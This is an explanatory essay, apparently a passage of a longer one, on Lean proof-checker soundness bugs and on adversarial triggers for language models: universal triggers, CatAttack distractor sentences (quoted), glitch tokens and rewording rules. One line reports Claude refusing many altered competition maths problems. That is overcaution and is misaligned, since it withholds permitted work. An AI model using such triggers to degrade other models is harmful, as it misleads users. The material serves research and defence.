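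The reduction still contained more than the fault, which led to different diagnoses. Brossard placed the fault in the projection, writing that the kernel failed to check whether the projection named the correct type. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists both this missing check and the one on the argument. But Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"* calls the projection "merely the payload" and treats the unchecked argument as the fault.

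The repair supports the Lean developers' diagnosis. De Moura's patch makes the kernel check the types of phantom arguments, and the current kernel rejects the example. Checking the arguments would not have helped if the official kernel had been unable to recognise a bad projection. Lean's developers later tightened the comparison of projections as a precaution.

Another distracting feature of the example is that it pads two expressions with irrelevant material until they have the same hash, a short number the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly. According to VulnCheck, this defeats the kernel's cache of earlier results and helps reach the flaw, but doesn't cause it.

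Lean's developers turned Gopinathan's example into a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned. The test is in the Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean proof checkers. Anyone who writes a new checker can run the test without knowing anything about the Collatz proof. In the published results, 15 of 19 entries correctly reject the example. Of the two that accept it, one is an old version of the official kernel and the other reads the file without checking it.

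People also used the explanation to look for related faults. The first patch checked only that the hidden argument had a valid type. Arthur Adjedj then raised a case in which the type being defined appears with parameters that change when they should stay fixed. Such an argument can have a valid type and still break the rules for inductive definitions. A second patch makes the kernel check the parameters too. Finding this case takes more understanding than blocking the reported example, because it requires working out what else the kernel could wrongly accept for the same reason.

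Defenders can also use the front end's check to look for such attacks. A reviewer could have a program write out every definition in a suspicious proof as ordinary Lean code, then examine those that Lean rejects when it reads the code back. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* points out that Kumar's bad definition fails this test. Trying to inspect the definition in Lean's interactive display also produces an error.

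### More errors in August

After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura lists six patches that resulted. The developers class three of the faults as soundness bugs and a fourth as a possible soundness bug in the notes for version 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026). The other two were not known to allow false proofs. Only one of the six faults affected people who used comparator without an independent checker.

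Selsam then reported another soundness bug, found with OpenAI's internal models, in how the kernel stores which expressions are equal. The kernel's equality test is conservative and sometimes rejects expressions that are equal, so it could confirm that *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* but not that *a* = *c*. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. After comparing *a* with *b* and *b* with *c*, it would accept that *a* = *c*, so the result depended on which comparisons it had already made.

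The answer is mathematically right, but it can still cause a problem because the kernel uses the test more than once while generating a recursor, the rule for reasoning by induction about a new type. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes an exploit that makes the answers differ between two passes. One part of the recursor then supplies only three arguments where another expects four.

The exploit uses this mismatch to turn a statement into `Bool`, the type whose two members are true and false. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal. If `Bool` counts as a statement, true and false are two proofs of it, so they must be equal, which is a contradiction.

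An OpenAI agent wrote two distinct exploits for this bug, and nanoda caught both. The fix makes the kernel record only the pairs it has compared. The developers also made the kernel check the recursors it generates, which it had not done before.

A different error led both Lean's kernel and nanoda to accept a false proof, according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.1. Lean normally prevents users from extracting data from a proof, since it treats all proofs of a statement as equal. To apply this restriction, the kernel has to recognise which expressions are statements. It did so by simplifying an expression's type as far as it could. If the simplification got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as a non-statement and skipped the restriction, when it should have reported an error. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have this bug.

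OpenAI's internal models also produced a variant that a narrow patch would have missed. The earlier exploit extracted data with a projection, so a stricter guard on projections would have stopped it. Lean's *Test "rec-of-subst-prop"* describes the variant, which uses a recursor and never triggers that guard. The fix stops both by making the kernel report an error when the simplification gets stuck. The developers had to apply it twice because another file still contained a copy of the old code.

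A minimal example does not always make such errors easy to understand. In Lean's export format, the test for the Collatz bug has about 1,100 lines, and the tests for these two August bugs have more than 5,000 each. The explanation of the recursor exploit also relies on hashes that match in one pass and differ in the other. A developer can use these tests to check a repair, but understanding them takes expert knowledge of the kernel.

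Other errors lay outside the kernel's logic. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object in memory. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the count overflow, so that Lean would release memory that was still in use. The developers judged that an attacker could extend this into a proof of False. Old versions of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers, could also give wrong results in rare cases.

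### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of code that Lean 4.33.1 marks as a successful proof. The security company found the underlying bug, which was not a kernel error, while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review.

The bug is in a function that extracts a piece of a text string. When the requested piece is one byte at an enormous position, far past the string's end, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but the faster compiled version returned the entire original string. The proof uses Lean's ordinary evaluator to establish that the piece is empty, and the compiled code to establish that the same piece reads "a truly marvelous proof". An empty string then equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the contradiction.

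This error did not come from the kernel. The proof uses the compiled result through the tactic `native_decide`, which adds an axiom stating that the compiled code gave the right answer. Lean's command for listing axioms shows this axiom alongside the three standard ones, so a reader who checked the list would have a clear warning. The list for Kumar's proof, by contrast, showed nothing unusual.

Lean's developers fixed the memory problem about three hours after the report, and took five days to make the logical definition and the compiled code agree. The case matters even to people who avoid `native_decide`, because it shows how a program can behave differently from the definition someone has reasoned about.

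### Do independent checkers help?

Seven weeks before the Collatz case, a presentation by Lean (2026) promoted independent kernels on the grounds that disagreements between them expose bugs "that neither would catch alone". The Collatz proof produced no such disagreement, at least with the version of nanoda that people first used.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as support for a much older objection to proof objects. Lean builds a complete proof object, which another program can check. Isabelle, the rival proof assistant that Lawrence Paulson created, doesn't need one because its programming language prevents any code outside the kernel from creating a theorem. Paulson compared keeping proof objects to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start either when the first one breaks down. Storing them takes a lot of memory, and on 30 July he knew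 of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the kernel had accepted.

De Moura answered two days later by citing the six mistakes that OpenAI's model had found. Nanoda had caught all of them. The Collatz attack had needed two bugs, and one was already fixed in the latest version of nanoda. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works if people keep their checkers up to date.

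The table sets out the evidence from July and August.

| Error in Lean | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Unchecked argument (Collatz) | A week-old version accepted the false proof |
| Six mistakes found with OpenAI's cybersecurity model | It caught all six |
| Equality depending on earlier questions | It caught both exploits |
| Failure to recognise a statement | It accepted the false proof |
| Overflowing memory count | It does not use the affected code |

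Paulson's claim that no independent checker had ever caught such an error no longer holds, because nanoda rejected both exploits of the equality bug. But the six mistakes are weaker evidence than they first seem, since two were not known to allow false proofs and only one affected comparator. Nanoda is also not known to have exposed a fake that someone was presenting as a real result in any of these cases.

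The Collatz and August cases also show why counting the false proofs that checkers catch is not enough. An attacker needs a false proof that every checker accepts, and adding a checker can only reduce the number of such proofs. If the checkers' errors were unrelated and proofs arrived at random, a proof that fooled two checkers would be very rare. But an attacker can search for one, and the unchecked argument made that search easier. Independent checkers are still worth running, but the chance that an attacker will get past them all can't be calculated from their individual error rates alone.

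Paulson also argues for a small kernel. Lean's kernel includes complicated machinery for inductive types, which is where the Collatz bug was. Paulson notes that several soundness bugs in Rocq, another proof assistant, formerly called Coq, came from its kernel's handling of recursive functions. Isabelle derives inductive types and recursive functions from a few simpler principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in those derivations cannot lead to a contradiction. This is slow work, which Paulson calls "honest toil", borrowing Bertrand Russell's contrast with the "theft" of postulating what one wants. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends the simpler systems HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, to people who care most about soundness.

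De Moura's evidence does not refute this argument, and some work on Lean is now moving in the same direction. Breitner has developed a tool that takes steps towards translating Lean's inductive types into simpler forms before checking them, and it caught both exploits of the equality bug. Adjedj is working on simpler kernels. Proof objects still have an advantage that Paulson's comparison leaves out, because a user can export them from the process that ran an untrusted program and check them in a clean process. De Moura considers this separation one of their main benefits.

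### Kernels with proofs of their own

Testing can find errors in a kernel but can't show that none remain. In October 2026, with version 4.35.0, Lean began to include con-leche, the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under Breitner's close supervision.

Consistency here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. It interprets `False` as the empty set, so `False` can't have a proof, because the proof would have to be a member of that set. The consistency proof covers con-leche's actual checking algorithm, so it rules out programming mistakes like the unchecked Collatz argument.

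Carneiro had been verifying lean4lean for some time when the Collatz bug appeared, but the consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, where lean4lean had the bug. De Moura says that completing that part of the proof would have revealed the bug. In October, he expected the verification to take a few more months.

Con-leche is also fast. When checking Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, it executes about 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Users can run it with the official kernel and the other supplied checkers through a single command, `lake check --paranoid`. But de Moura concedes that the current approach to external checking does not scale to the largest AI-generated proofs, one of which exceeds 50 million lines. This partly supports Paulson's complaint that proof objects are a burden.

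The consistency proof still depends on several assumptions. The first is that the set theory behind the model is itself consistent. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains how a type theory of this kind translates into set theory. The translation uses the standard axioms (ZFC) plus a hierarchy of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. A contradiction in that theory would be a crisis for mathematics as well as for Lean.

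The next, more practical assumption is that Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof correctly. An undiscovered bug in that kernel could have let through a mistake in the proof. This is less circular than it may seem, because the mistake would have to either exploit the bug by accident or be deliberate and escape Breitner's notice. But the possibility isn't purely theoretical, since a model wrote the proof and other models have found ways to make this same kernel accept invalid proofs.

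Con-leche also relies on Lean's compiler and runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and arithmetic while a program runs. The proof is about the algorithm as written in Lean, so if the compiler translates the algorithm incorrectly, the compiled program may accept a proof that the algorithm would reject. The string function in the Trail of Bits case had this sort of mismatch, and the overflowing memory count was a fault in the runtime.

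To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing a second kernel called con-ron, and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. The Rust compiler and runtime are unlikely to contain the same bug as Lean's, so checking a proof with both kernels gives strong protection against such bugs. It gives much less protection against an error in the consistency proof, because con-ron follows the same algorithm and depends on the same proof.

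## Language models: short texts that cause wrong answers

The errors in Lean's kernel were in code that a programmer could read. A language model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training, so a person can know which text makes a model fail without knowing why. People have searched for triggers, which are short texts that make a model fail when added to many different inputs. These searches have sometimes helped people find a cause, but others have given them only a phrase to copy.

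### How a search finds a trigger

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenisers build this vocabulary from a sample of text by joining neighbouring pieces that often occur together. For example, "t" and "h" become "th", and then "th" and "e" become "the". The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts.

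Trying every possible trigger is impractical, since three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used a shortcut that requires access to the model's internal numbers. They chose a wrong answer and used the loss to measure how far the model was from giving it. They then searched for the trigger with the lowest average loss over many inputs.

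The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the". At each position it calculates the gradient *g*, which shows how the loss responds to small changes in the embedding there. Replacing a token that has embedding *e* with one that has embedding *e*′ should change the loss by about

(*e*′ − *e*) · *g*

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, "the" was (1, 2) and the gradient was (0.5, −1). A word at (0, 4) would change the loss by (−1 × 0.5) + (2 × −1) = −2.5, while a word at (2, 2) would raise it by 0.5. These estimates are rough, so the search runs the most promising words through the model, keeps the best and repeats the process with new inputs.

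The search produced the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" to fool a program that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the phrase to the start of positive reviews reduced the program's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. Anyone can copy the phrase, but it is hard to guess from it which other words would work.

### From trigger words to a bias in the data

Wallace and colleagues got further with SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. A model has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "a man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "a person is making music".

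Adding a single word before the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94 to 0.55 per cent. Random guessing would get about a third right, so the word pushed the models towards a particular wrong answer. One model labelled 99.43 per cent of these pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added. Negation might explain the effect of "nobody", but not that of "championship", which also left all three models below 1 per cent accuracy. The search for these words used only two of the models, but the words also worked on the third.

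In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues had shown that certain words in SNLI hypotheses tend to go with certain labels. Wallace and colleagues checked their triggers against this bias using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word and label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ]

If a third of all hypotheses were contradictions, but 90 per cent of those containing a certain word were contradictions, the fraction would be 2.7 and the PMI would be positive. A word that is equally common under every label has a PMI of zero. The trigger words had very high PMI with the labels they caused, and "nobody" ranked first on the list. A model could therefore do well in training by treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, without comparing the two sentences.

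Wallace and colleagues then used the explanation to choose new triggers. They placed words with the highest PMI for contradiction before hypotheses that the premise entailed. One model's accuracy fell from 89.46 per cent to 2.26 with "no", 1.45 with "tv" and 3.77 with "naked". Choosing these words requires only the labelled sentences and a way to count words, not access to the model. The search showed that a single biased word could override everything else in the pair, although it did not discover the bias.

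The triggers were much less effective at making models label contradictions as entailments, cutting accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models lean towards entailment when the premise and hypothesis share many words. A fixed trigger can't share words with every premise, so it can't exploit this tendency.

The explanation was less complete for SQuAD, a test in which a model answers a question by picking words from a paragraph. The trigger contained a false answer, such as "new york", surrounded by other words. One model answered "new york" to 46.7 per cent of "where" questions. When the team swapped in "los angeles" without a new search, the model gave that answer 49.2 per cent of the time. When they cut every question down to its question word, the "who", "when" and "where" triggers worked every time. The models were evidently choosing text that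 looked like the right type of answer. But triggers built from words that commonly appear next to real answers did, at best, only slightly better than the false answer alone.

Trimming made some triggers transfer better. Removing any word made them less effective against the original model, but a shortened "where" trigger fooled a different model 51.3 per cent of the time, up from at most 30.7 per cent before trimming. Some of the words had apparently exploited quirks of the original model. The team chose which words to remove by testing on the second model, so the 51.3 per cent is partly a result of tuning.

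A six-token trigger also made the text generator GPT-2 produce racist text, and the same trigger worked on a larger version of the model. Wallace and colleagues call the trigger nonsensical and don't identify why it works. Researchers have since searched for texts that defeat a model's safety training.

### CatAttack

A more recent method searches for ordinary sentences and doesn't need the target model's internal numbers. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses it against DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Because R1 is slow and expensive to run, the search used DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same company, in its place.

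An attacker model, GPT-4o, added text before or after a maths problem without changing the problem. V3 answered, and a judge model compared its answer with the known solution. If V3 was right, the attacker received a record of the failed attempt and tried again, up to 20 times. The team then gave R1 the versions that V3 had answered incorrectly.

| Stage | Maths problems |
|---|---|
| Sampled | 2,000 |
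| V3 solved them without added text | 1,618 |
| V3 failed with added text | 574 |
| R1 also failed | 114 |

People then had to check the finds. Only about 60 per cent of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and in about 80 per cent of those R1's answer was really wrong. If these shares apply to all 114, about 55 were genuine failures. The researchers looked among them for additions that did not depend on the particular problem, and chose three:

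- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

In one example, V3 had to find the probability of at least ten heads in 12 coin flips, given that the first two are heads. It correctly answered 7/128 on the original problem, but answered 7/32 when the sentence about cats was added.

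Rajeev and colleagues tested the three sentences on 225 other problems, running each version six times. They also tested a smaller model trained on R1's answers. The table shows the error rate as a multiple of the rate without added text, assuming the paper gives the results in the same order as the sentences.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Savings advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
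| Sleeping cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Around 175? | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The sentence about cats had no measurable effect on R1, although the paper's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The bottom row is also hard to interpret, because it counts a problem as a failure if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. R1's ordinary error rate was 1.5 per cent. Even if the sentences had no effect, three independent tries would produce at least one error with probability 1 − 0.985³, or about 4.4 per cent. The measured rate was 4.5 per cent. Models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems, so the rate expected by chance is probably lower than 4.4 per cent. But the paper doesn't make clear whether its comparison allows for the extra tries, so the single-sentence results are a safer guide, and in those the most effective sentence doubled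 R1's errors.

The sample is also small. An error rate of 1.5 per cent is three or four of the 225 problems, and 4.5 per cent is about ten.

### What a 300 per cent increase means

The abstract reports an increase of more than 300 per cent in the likelihood of a wrong answer. An increase of *r* per cent turns an error rate *b* into

*b* × (1 + *r*/100)

so a 300 per cent increase means four times as many errors. Out of 1,000 problems, R1 would normally get 15 wrong. A 300 per cent increase would make that 60, but the measured rate of 4.5 per cent gives 45, which is an increase of 200 per cent. The abstract seems to have confused "300 per cent of" with "300 per cent more than". The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* correctly describes the error rate as tripled.

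Even when the percentage is right, readers need the base rate to know how many errors were added. A 300 per cent increase means 45 extra errors for a model that normally gets 15 problems wrong, but 600 for one that normally gets 200 wrong. If a model already gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong, a 300 per cent increase is impossible.

Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?* describes a later version of the study with 1,000 school-level problems and more models, some of which became up to 700 per cent more likely to be wrong. A model whose error rate rose that much could still be right on 92 problems out of 100 if it had started at 1 per cent, whereas on SNLI an increase of nearly 900 per cent took the error rate from about 10 to 99 per cent.

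### What people learned from the three sentences

Anyone can reproduce the exploit by typing the sentences, but it is harder to notice that they work. R1 will still solve most problems correctly with any of them attached, so a user who tries one a few times will probably see nothing unusual.

Answers also tended to get longer. R1's response was more than twice as long as its response to the original problem in 16.2 per cent of cases. For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, the figures were 9.9 and 6.0 per cent. Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often a response doubles in length when a model answers the same problem twice, so some of this may be ordinary variation.

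The question about 175 is the easiest to understand. R1 correctly answered 61 on one geometry problem, using 2,346 tokens. With the question added, it used 16,420 tokens, ran into a contradiction and settled on 175, explaining that the problem had suggested a number near there. The question acts as a false hint, so it isn't really irrelevant text. Lam et al. (2025) found a similar effect in *CodeCrash*, where plausible but wrong hints in questions about computer code made reasoning models use two to three times as many tokens.

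No comparable explanation exists for the savings advice. A person can classify it as general advice and write similar sentences, but the category doesn't predict which of them will work or on which problems. According to Weights & Biases, one defence, telling models to ignore unrelated statements, reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Further training made some models more robust, but triggers absent from that training still caused failures.

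In September 2026, researchers were still looking for the reason an irrelevant clause can lead a model to a wrong answer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tries to identify which parts of the model are responsible. It notes that earlier studies had described the failure without locating it inside the model. One of those studies found that such a clause cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

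### Newer models

By 2026, irrelevant text had little effect on the average accuracy of the strongest models. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at four levels of reasoning effort. Adding text unrelated to the task changed their accuracy by between −2.1 and +0.3 percentage points, with the largest drop when reasoning was switched off. The added text also did not lengthen GPT-5.5's reasoning at high effort, which averaged 516 tokens with the text and 522 without it.

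Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, which is the warning in the paper's subtitle. If 20 answers in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 20 others go from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, but 20 users now get a wrong answer instead of a correct one.

Other tests also found that leading models are mostly robust, but that weaker ones remain fragile. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) added unnecessary steps to the reasoning given to models, which changed the accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude 4.5 models by at most one percentage point. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed alterations to the text of competition maths problems. Most leading models coped well, although Claude refused many of the altered problems. Models with downloadable weights lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average. In *DAGGER* (2026), distracting details lowered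 the scores of reasoning models, such as the fairly small Qwen 3-8B, by 14 to 20 points. The most harmful details were quantities belonging to a related person or object, which look as though they might matter.

A search aimed at the newer models might still succeed despite these results. Text that a person picks or a fixed rule produces only tests how a model copes with distraction in general. Similarly, the adversary found the rings even though KataGo was superhuman in ordinary games.

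### Glitch tokens

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins came across a different kind of failure by accident, which they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They were using a clustering program to group tokens with similar embeddings, and wanted to see whether the tokens in each group were related in meaning. To find out what a group was about, they looked up the token nearest its centre. The same strange strings kept appearing, among them "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens turned out to lie close to the centre of the entire vocabulary, though the researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that they had the smallest embeddings.

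Googling the strings explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT about them. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for "TheNitromeFan" it answered "182". An older GPT-3 model replied to such requests with insults or remarks like "I can't hear you". Anyone could reproduce the failure by typing the string. The spelling has to be exact, including any space in front, because a small change can split the text into ordinary tokens.

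Rumbelow and Watkins then asked the older model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. It repeated all but a few thousand. They gave the rest to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and 374 still caused problems. About 241 of these were confusing, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 or so made the models stall or say something unrelated.

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a possible, partial explanation. Many of the strings looked like Reddit usernames, game logs or code from online shops. The tokeniser's vocabulary had come from web text that included such material, but the developers chose the model's training text more carefully. A string could therefore be common enough to get its own token but appear so rarely in training that the model never learned what to do with it.

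By 14 February 2023 OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the tokens still caused strange behaviour in some of its other models.

### Using the cause to find more

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) reasoned from the explanation that, in many models, a token that never appears in the training text should end up with an input embedding close to zero. Training in these models changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears, apart from weight decay, a routine step that shrinks numbers towards zero. A program can therefore find such tokens by measuring the length of every embedding.

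Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, so this test doesn't work on them. But at every step, training also lowers the score of tokens that are not the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct all receive similar adjustments, and their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, called the result *u*, and calculated for every other embedding *e*

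1 − (*e* · *u*) / (|*e*| |*u*|)

where |*e*| is the length of *e*. The value is near zero for embeddings that point the same way as *u*.

They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and found that these measures closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training. They also prompted the model to repeat tokens, and counted a token as faulty if the model gave it a probability below 1 per cent. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 were faulty. The 993 tokens that the method ranked as most suspect included 175 of these, or 92 per cent. About one in six of the 993 was faulty, compared with one in 3,000 of the other tokens.

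In the models tested, typically between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary was faulty. If the cause is a mismatch between the text used to train the tokeniser and the text used to train the model, models that use another model's tokeniser should have more faulty tokens, and the table shows that they do.

| Model | Tokeniser | Faulty tokens among the suspects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Its own | 67 of 999 |
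| GPT-J | From GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | From GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | Built from the model's own training data | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 | From GPT-NeoX | 178 of 993 |

The models differ in other ways too, so the table isn't a controlled experiment, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

Tokenisers build long tokens by joining shorter ones, which also leaves fragments behind. Once "TheNitromeFan" has its own token, the shorter "TheNitrome" stays in the vocabulary but almost never occurs alone. Land and Bartolo used such fragments to predict failures in models whose weights they couldn't inspect. They searched the published tokeniser for Claude 2 for long tokens contained in even longer ones, and confirmed that some caused problems in Claude 2.1. None affected Claude 3, which apparently uses a different tokeniser. They also drew up a list of suspect tokens from models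 that share a tokeniser with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them.

GPT-4o has a new tokeniser, so the old list of faulty tokens no longer applied. Land and Bartolo analysed the new vocabulary and found more, including several that seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

The explanation predicts which tokens will fail, but not how. It doesn't account for why "SolidGoldMagikarp" became "distribute", or why some requests produced insults. Land and Bartolo also note that their test misses some tokens that cause trouble in other settings.

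### A phrase to copy or a cause to use

People traced SNLI's trigger words and the glitch tokens to causes that they could use to find new failures. Some searches output a general rule directly, but in these cases people had to work out the rule themselves by looking at how the model had learned. The word counts and the mismatch between tokeniser and training text are facts about data, which a person can inspect without decoding the model's internal numbers. Rajeev and colleagues' savings advice does not point to anything similar in R1's training data, so a person can do little more than copy it or guess at variations.

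Glitch tokens were also an easier problem because Rumbelow and Watkins could test all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary one at a time. The same vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, so nobody can check every sentence that might distract a model from a maths problem.

The difference also affects repairs. A developer who knows only CatAttack's three sentences can filter them out or train the model to ignore them, but a fourth sentence may still work. Developers can prevent most glitch tokens by building the tokeniser from text that resembles the training data, as Land and Bartolo recommend, and by checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run, before the full one.

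## Searches that return a rule instead of a single failing input

People had to work out that SNLI's trigger words reflected a bias in the data. A search can do part of this work if it returns a statement that a person can read, test and apply, such as "this model often gets a question wrong when you replace *What* with *Which*". But such a search finds only failures that fit the chosen kind of statement, so it would never return the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes".

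### Rules for rewording a sentence

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, searched for find-and-replace rules that keep a sentence's meaning but change a model's answer. Their method needs only the model's answers, not its internal numbers.

The search begins by paraphrasing. A program translates a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English, which produces many rewordings, each with a probability. These probabilities are not comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases has to share the probability among them. The program therefore compares the probability of getting the rewording *x*′ with the probability of getting the original sentence *x* back unchanged:

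score = min(1, P(*x*′ | *x*) / P(*x* | *x*))

If a question comes back unchanged with probability 0.2 and as a certain rewording with probability 0.05, the rewording scores 0.25, the ratio of the two. The researchers used crowd workers' judgements to set a cut-off, and rewordings that score above it count as equivalent. The program keeps every equivalent rewording that turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

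The program then generalises from each failure it finds. Suppose a model fails when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?". The shortest rule that describes the change is *What* → *Which*. The program also generates a narrower rule that includes the next word, *What color* → *Which color*, and one that uses parts of speech, *What* + noun → *Which* + noun. It applies the candidates to other sentences and drops any that preserve the meaning less than 90 per cent of the time. *What* → *Which* fails this test because it produces questions like "Which is he doing?".

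Finally, the program picks a short list of rules that together break as many answers as possible. For each sentence, it counts only the highest-scoring rewording that any rule on the list produces, so a rule that repeats another adds nothing. Suppose rule A breaks questions 1 to 5, rule B breaks questions 1 to 4, and rule C breaks only question 6, all with equal scores. The best pair is A and C, although B breaks more questions than C. Checking every list would take too long, so the program repeatedly adds whichever rule raises the total most. This method guarantees at least 63 per cent (1 − 1/*e*) of the best possible total.

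The noun rule, which replaces "What" with "Which" before a noun, turned 3.9 per cent of the correct answers from a model that answers questions about pictures into wrong ones. For example, the model correctly answered "wood" to "What kind of floor is it?" but answered "marble" to "Which kind of floor is it?" For another picture, it correctly answered "gray" to "What color is the jet?" but answered "white" to "Which color is the jet?"

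Here the cause was also easy to find. Every question in the training data began with *What*, *Where*, *When*, *Who*, *Why* or *How*, so the model had never been trained on *Which*. Someone who knows this can also try *Whose*. Other rules are just as easy to apply but harder to explain. For a model that answers questions about a text, adding a second question mark turned 3 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones. Asked "How long is the Rhine??", it answered "more than 1,050,000" instead of 1,230 km.

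### Experts with and without the search

Ribeiro and colleagues first compared people with the program at rewording single sentences. They took 100 picture questions and 100 film reviews that the models handled correctly, and gave crowd workers ten attempts at each. Other workers judged whether the rewordings kept the original meaning. On the picture questions, people working alone succeeded 34 per cent of the time, the program's top-ranked rewording 36 per cent, and people choosing from the program's five best rewordings 45 per cent. The corresponding rates for the film reviews were 25, 26 and 33 per cent.

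In the second study, 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing wrote up to ten rules for each task and immediately saw how many correct answers each rule made wrong. They then reviewed 20 of the program's rules and accepted those that preserved the meaning. At most ten of the accepted rules counted.

| Rules | Correct answers broken, picture questions | Correct answers broken, film reviews |
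|---|---|---|
| Experts' own | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Program's, after experts' review | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Both together | 15.7% | 12.5% |

Checking rules was also quicker than writing them, averaging 10.1 minutes against 16.9 for the picture questions and 5.4 against 12.9 for the reviews.

The study did not measure how well the program's rules worked before experts reviewed them. For picture questions, the experts accepted only 8.7 of the 20 rules on average, compared with 17.3 for film reviews. One rejected rule turned "Where are the water bottles?" into "Where is the water bottles?". Experts also wrote their own rules, and about half of the answers these broke were ones the accepted rules had missed. People can restructure a whole sentence, which the translation method rarely does. For example, they can change "Where is the blue van?" to "What is the blue van's location?".

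Ribeiro and colleagues also used the rules to repair both models, by applying the most widely accepted ones to the training data and retraining. The share of correct answers that the rules turned wrong fell from 12.6 per cent for each model to 1.4 per cent for the picture-question model and 3.4 per cent for the review model, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy. But the test used the same rules as the retraining, so the models may still fail on other kinds of rewording, as KataGo kept losing to new rings.

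### Copy/paste attacks on image classifiers

A search can also produce something a person can name. Small patches that fool an image classifier usually look like coloured noise. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) searched by adjusting the internal numbers of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so their patches contained recognisable shapes. When they searched for patches that make a classifier mistake bees for flies wherever the patch is placed in the picture, the results were full of coloured circles.

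The classifier may classify a bee with colourful balls as a fly, or the patch could contain some other pattern that people don't notice, and the circles might be irrelevant. To test this, the researchers pasted a photo of a traffic light, an ordinary object with coloured circles, into a picture of a bee. The classifier's output changed from "bee" with 55 per cent confidence to "fly" with 97 per cent confidence.

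Pasting in the photo is a good test because the photo has the same circles as the patch but did not come from the search, so it is unlikely to contain the same hidden pattern. More generally, if someone can produce new failures from a description alone, the description has captured something that matters.

The bee result doesn't show how often this works. For most of their attacks, the researchers tried up to ten ordinary pictures and presented the six of 50 source images on which the paste had the most effect.

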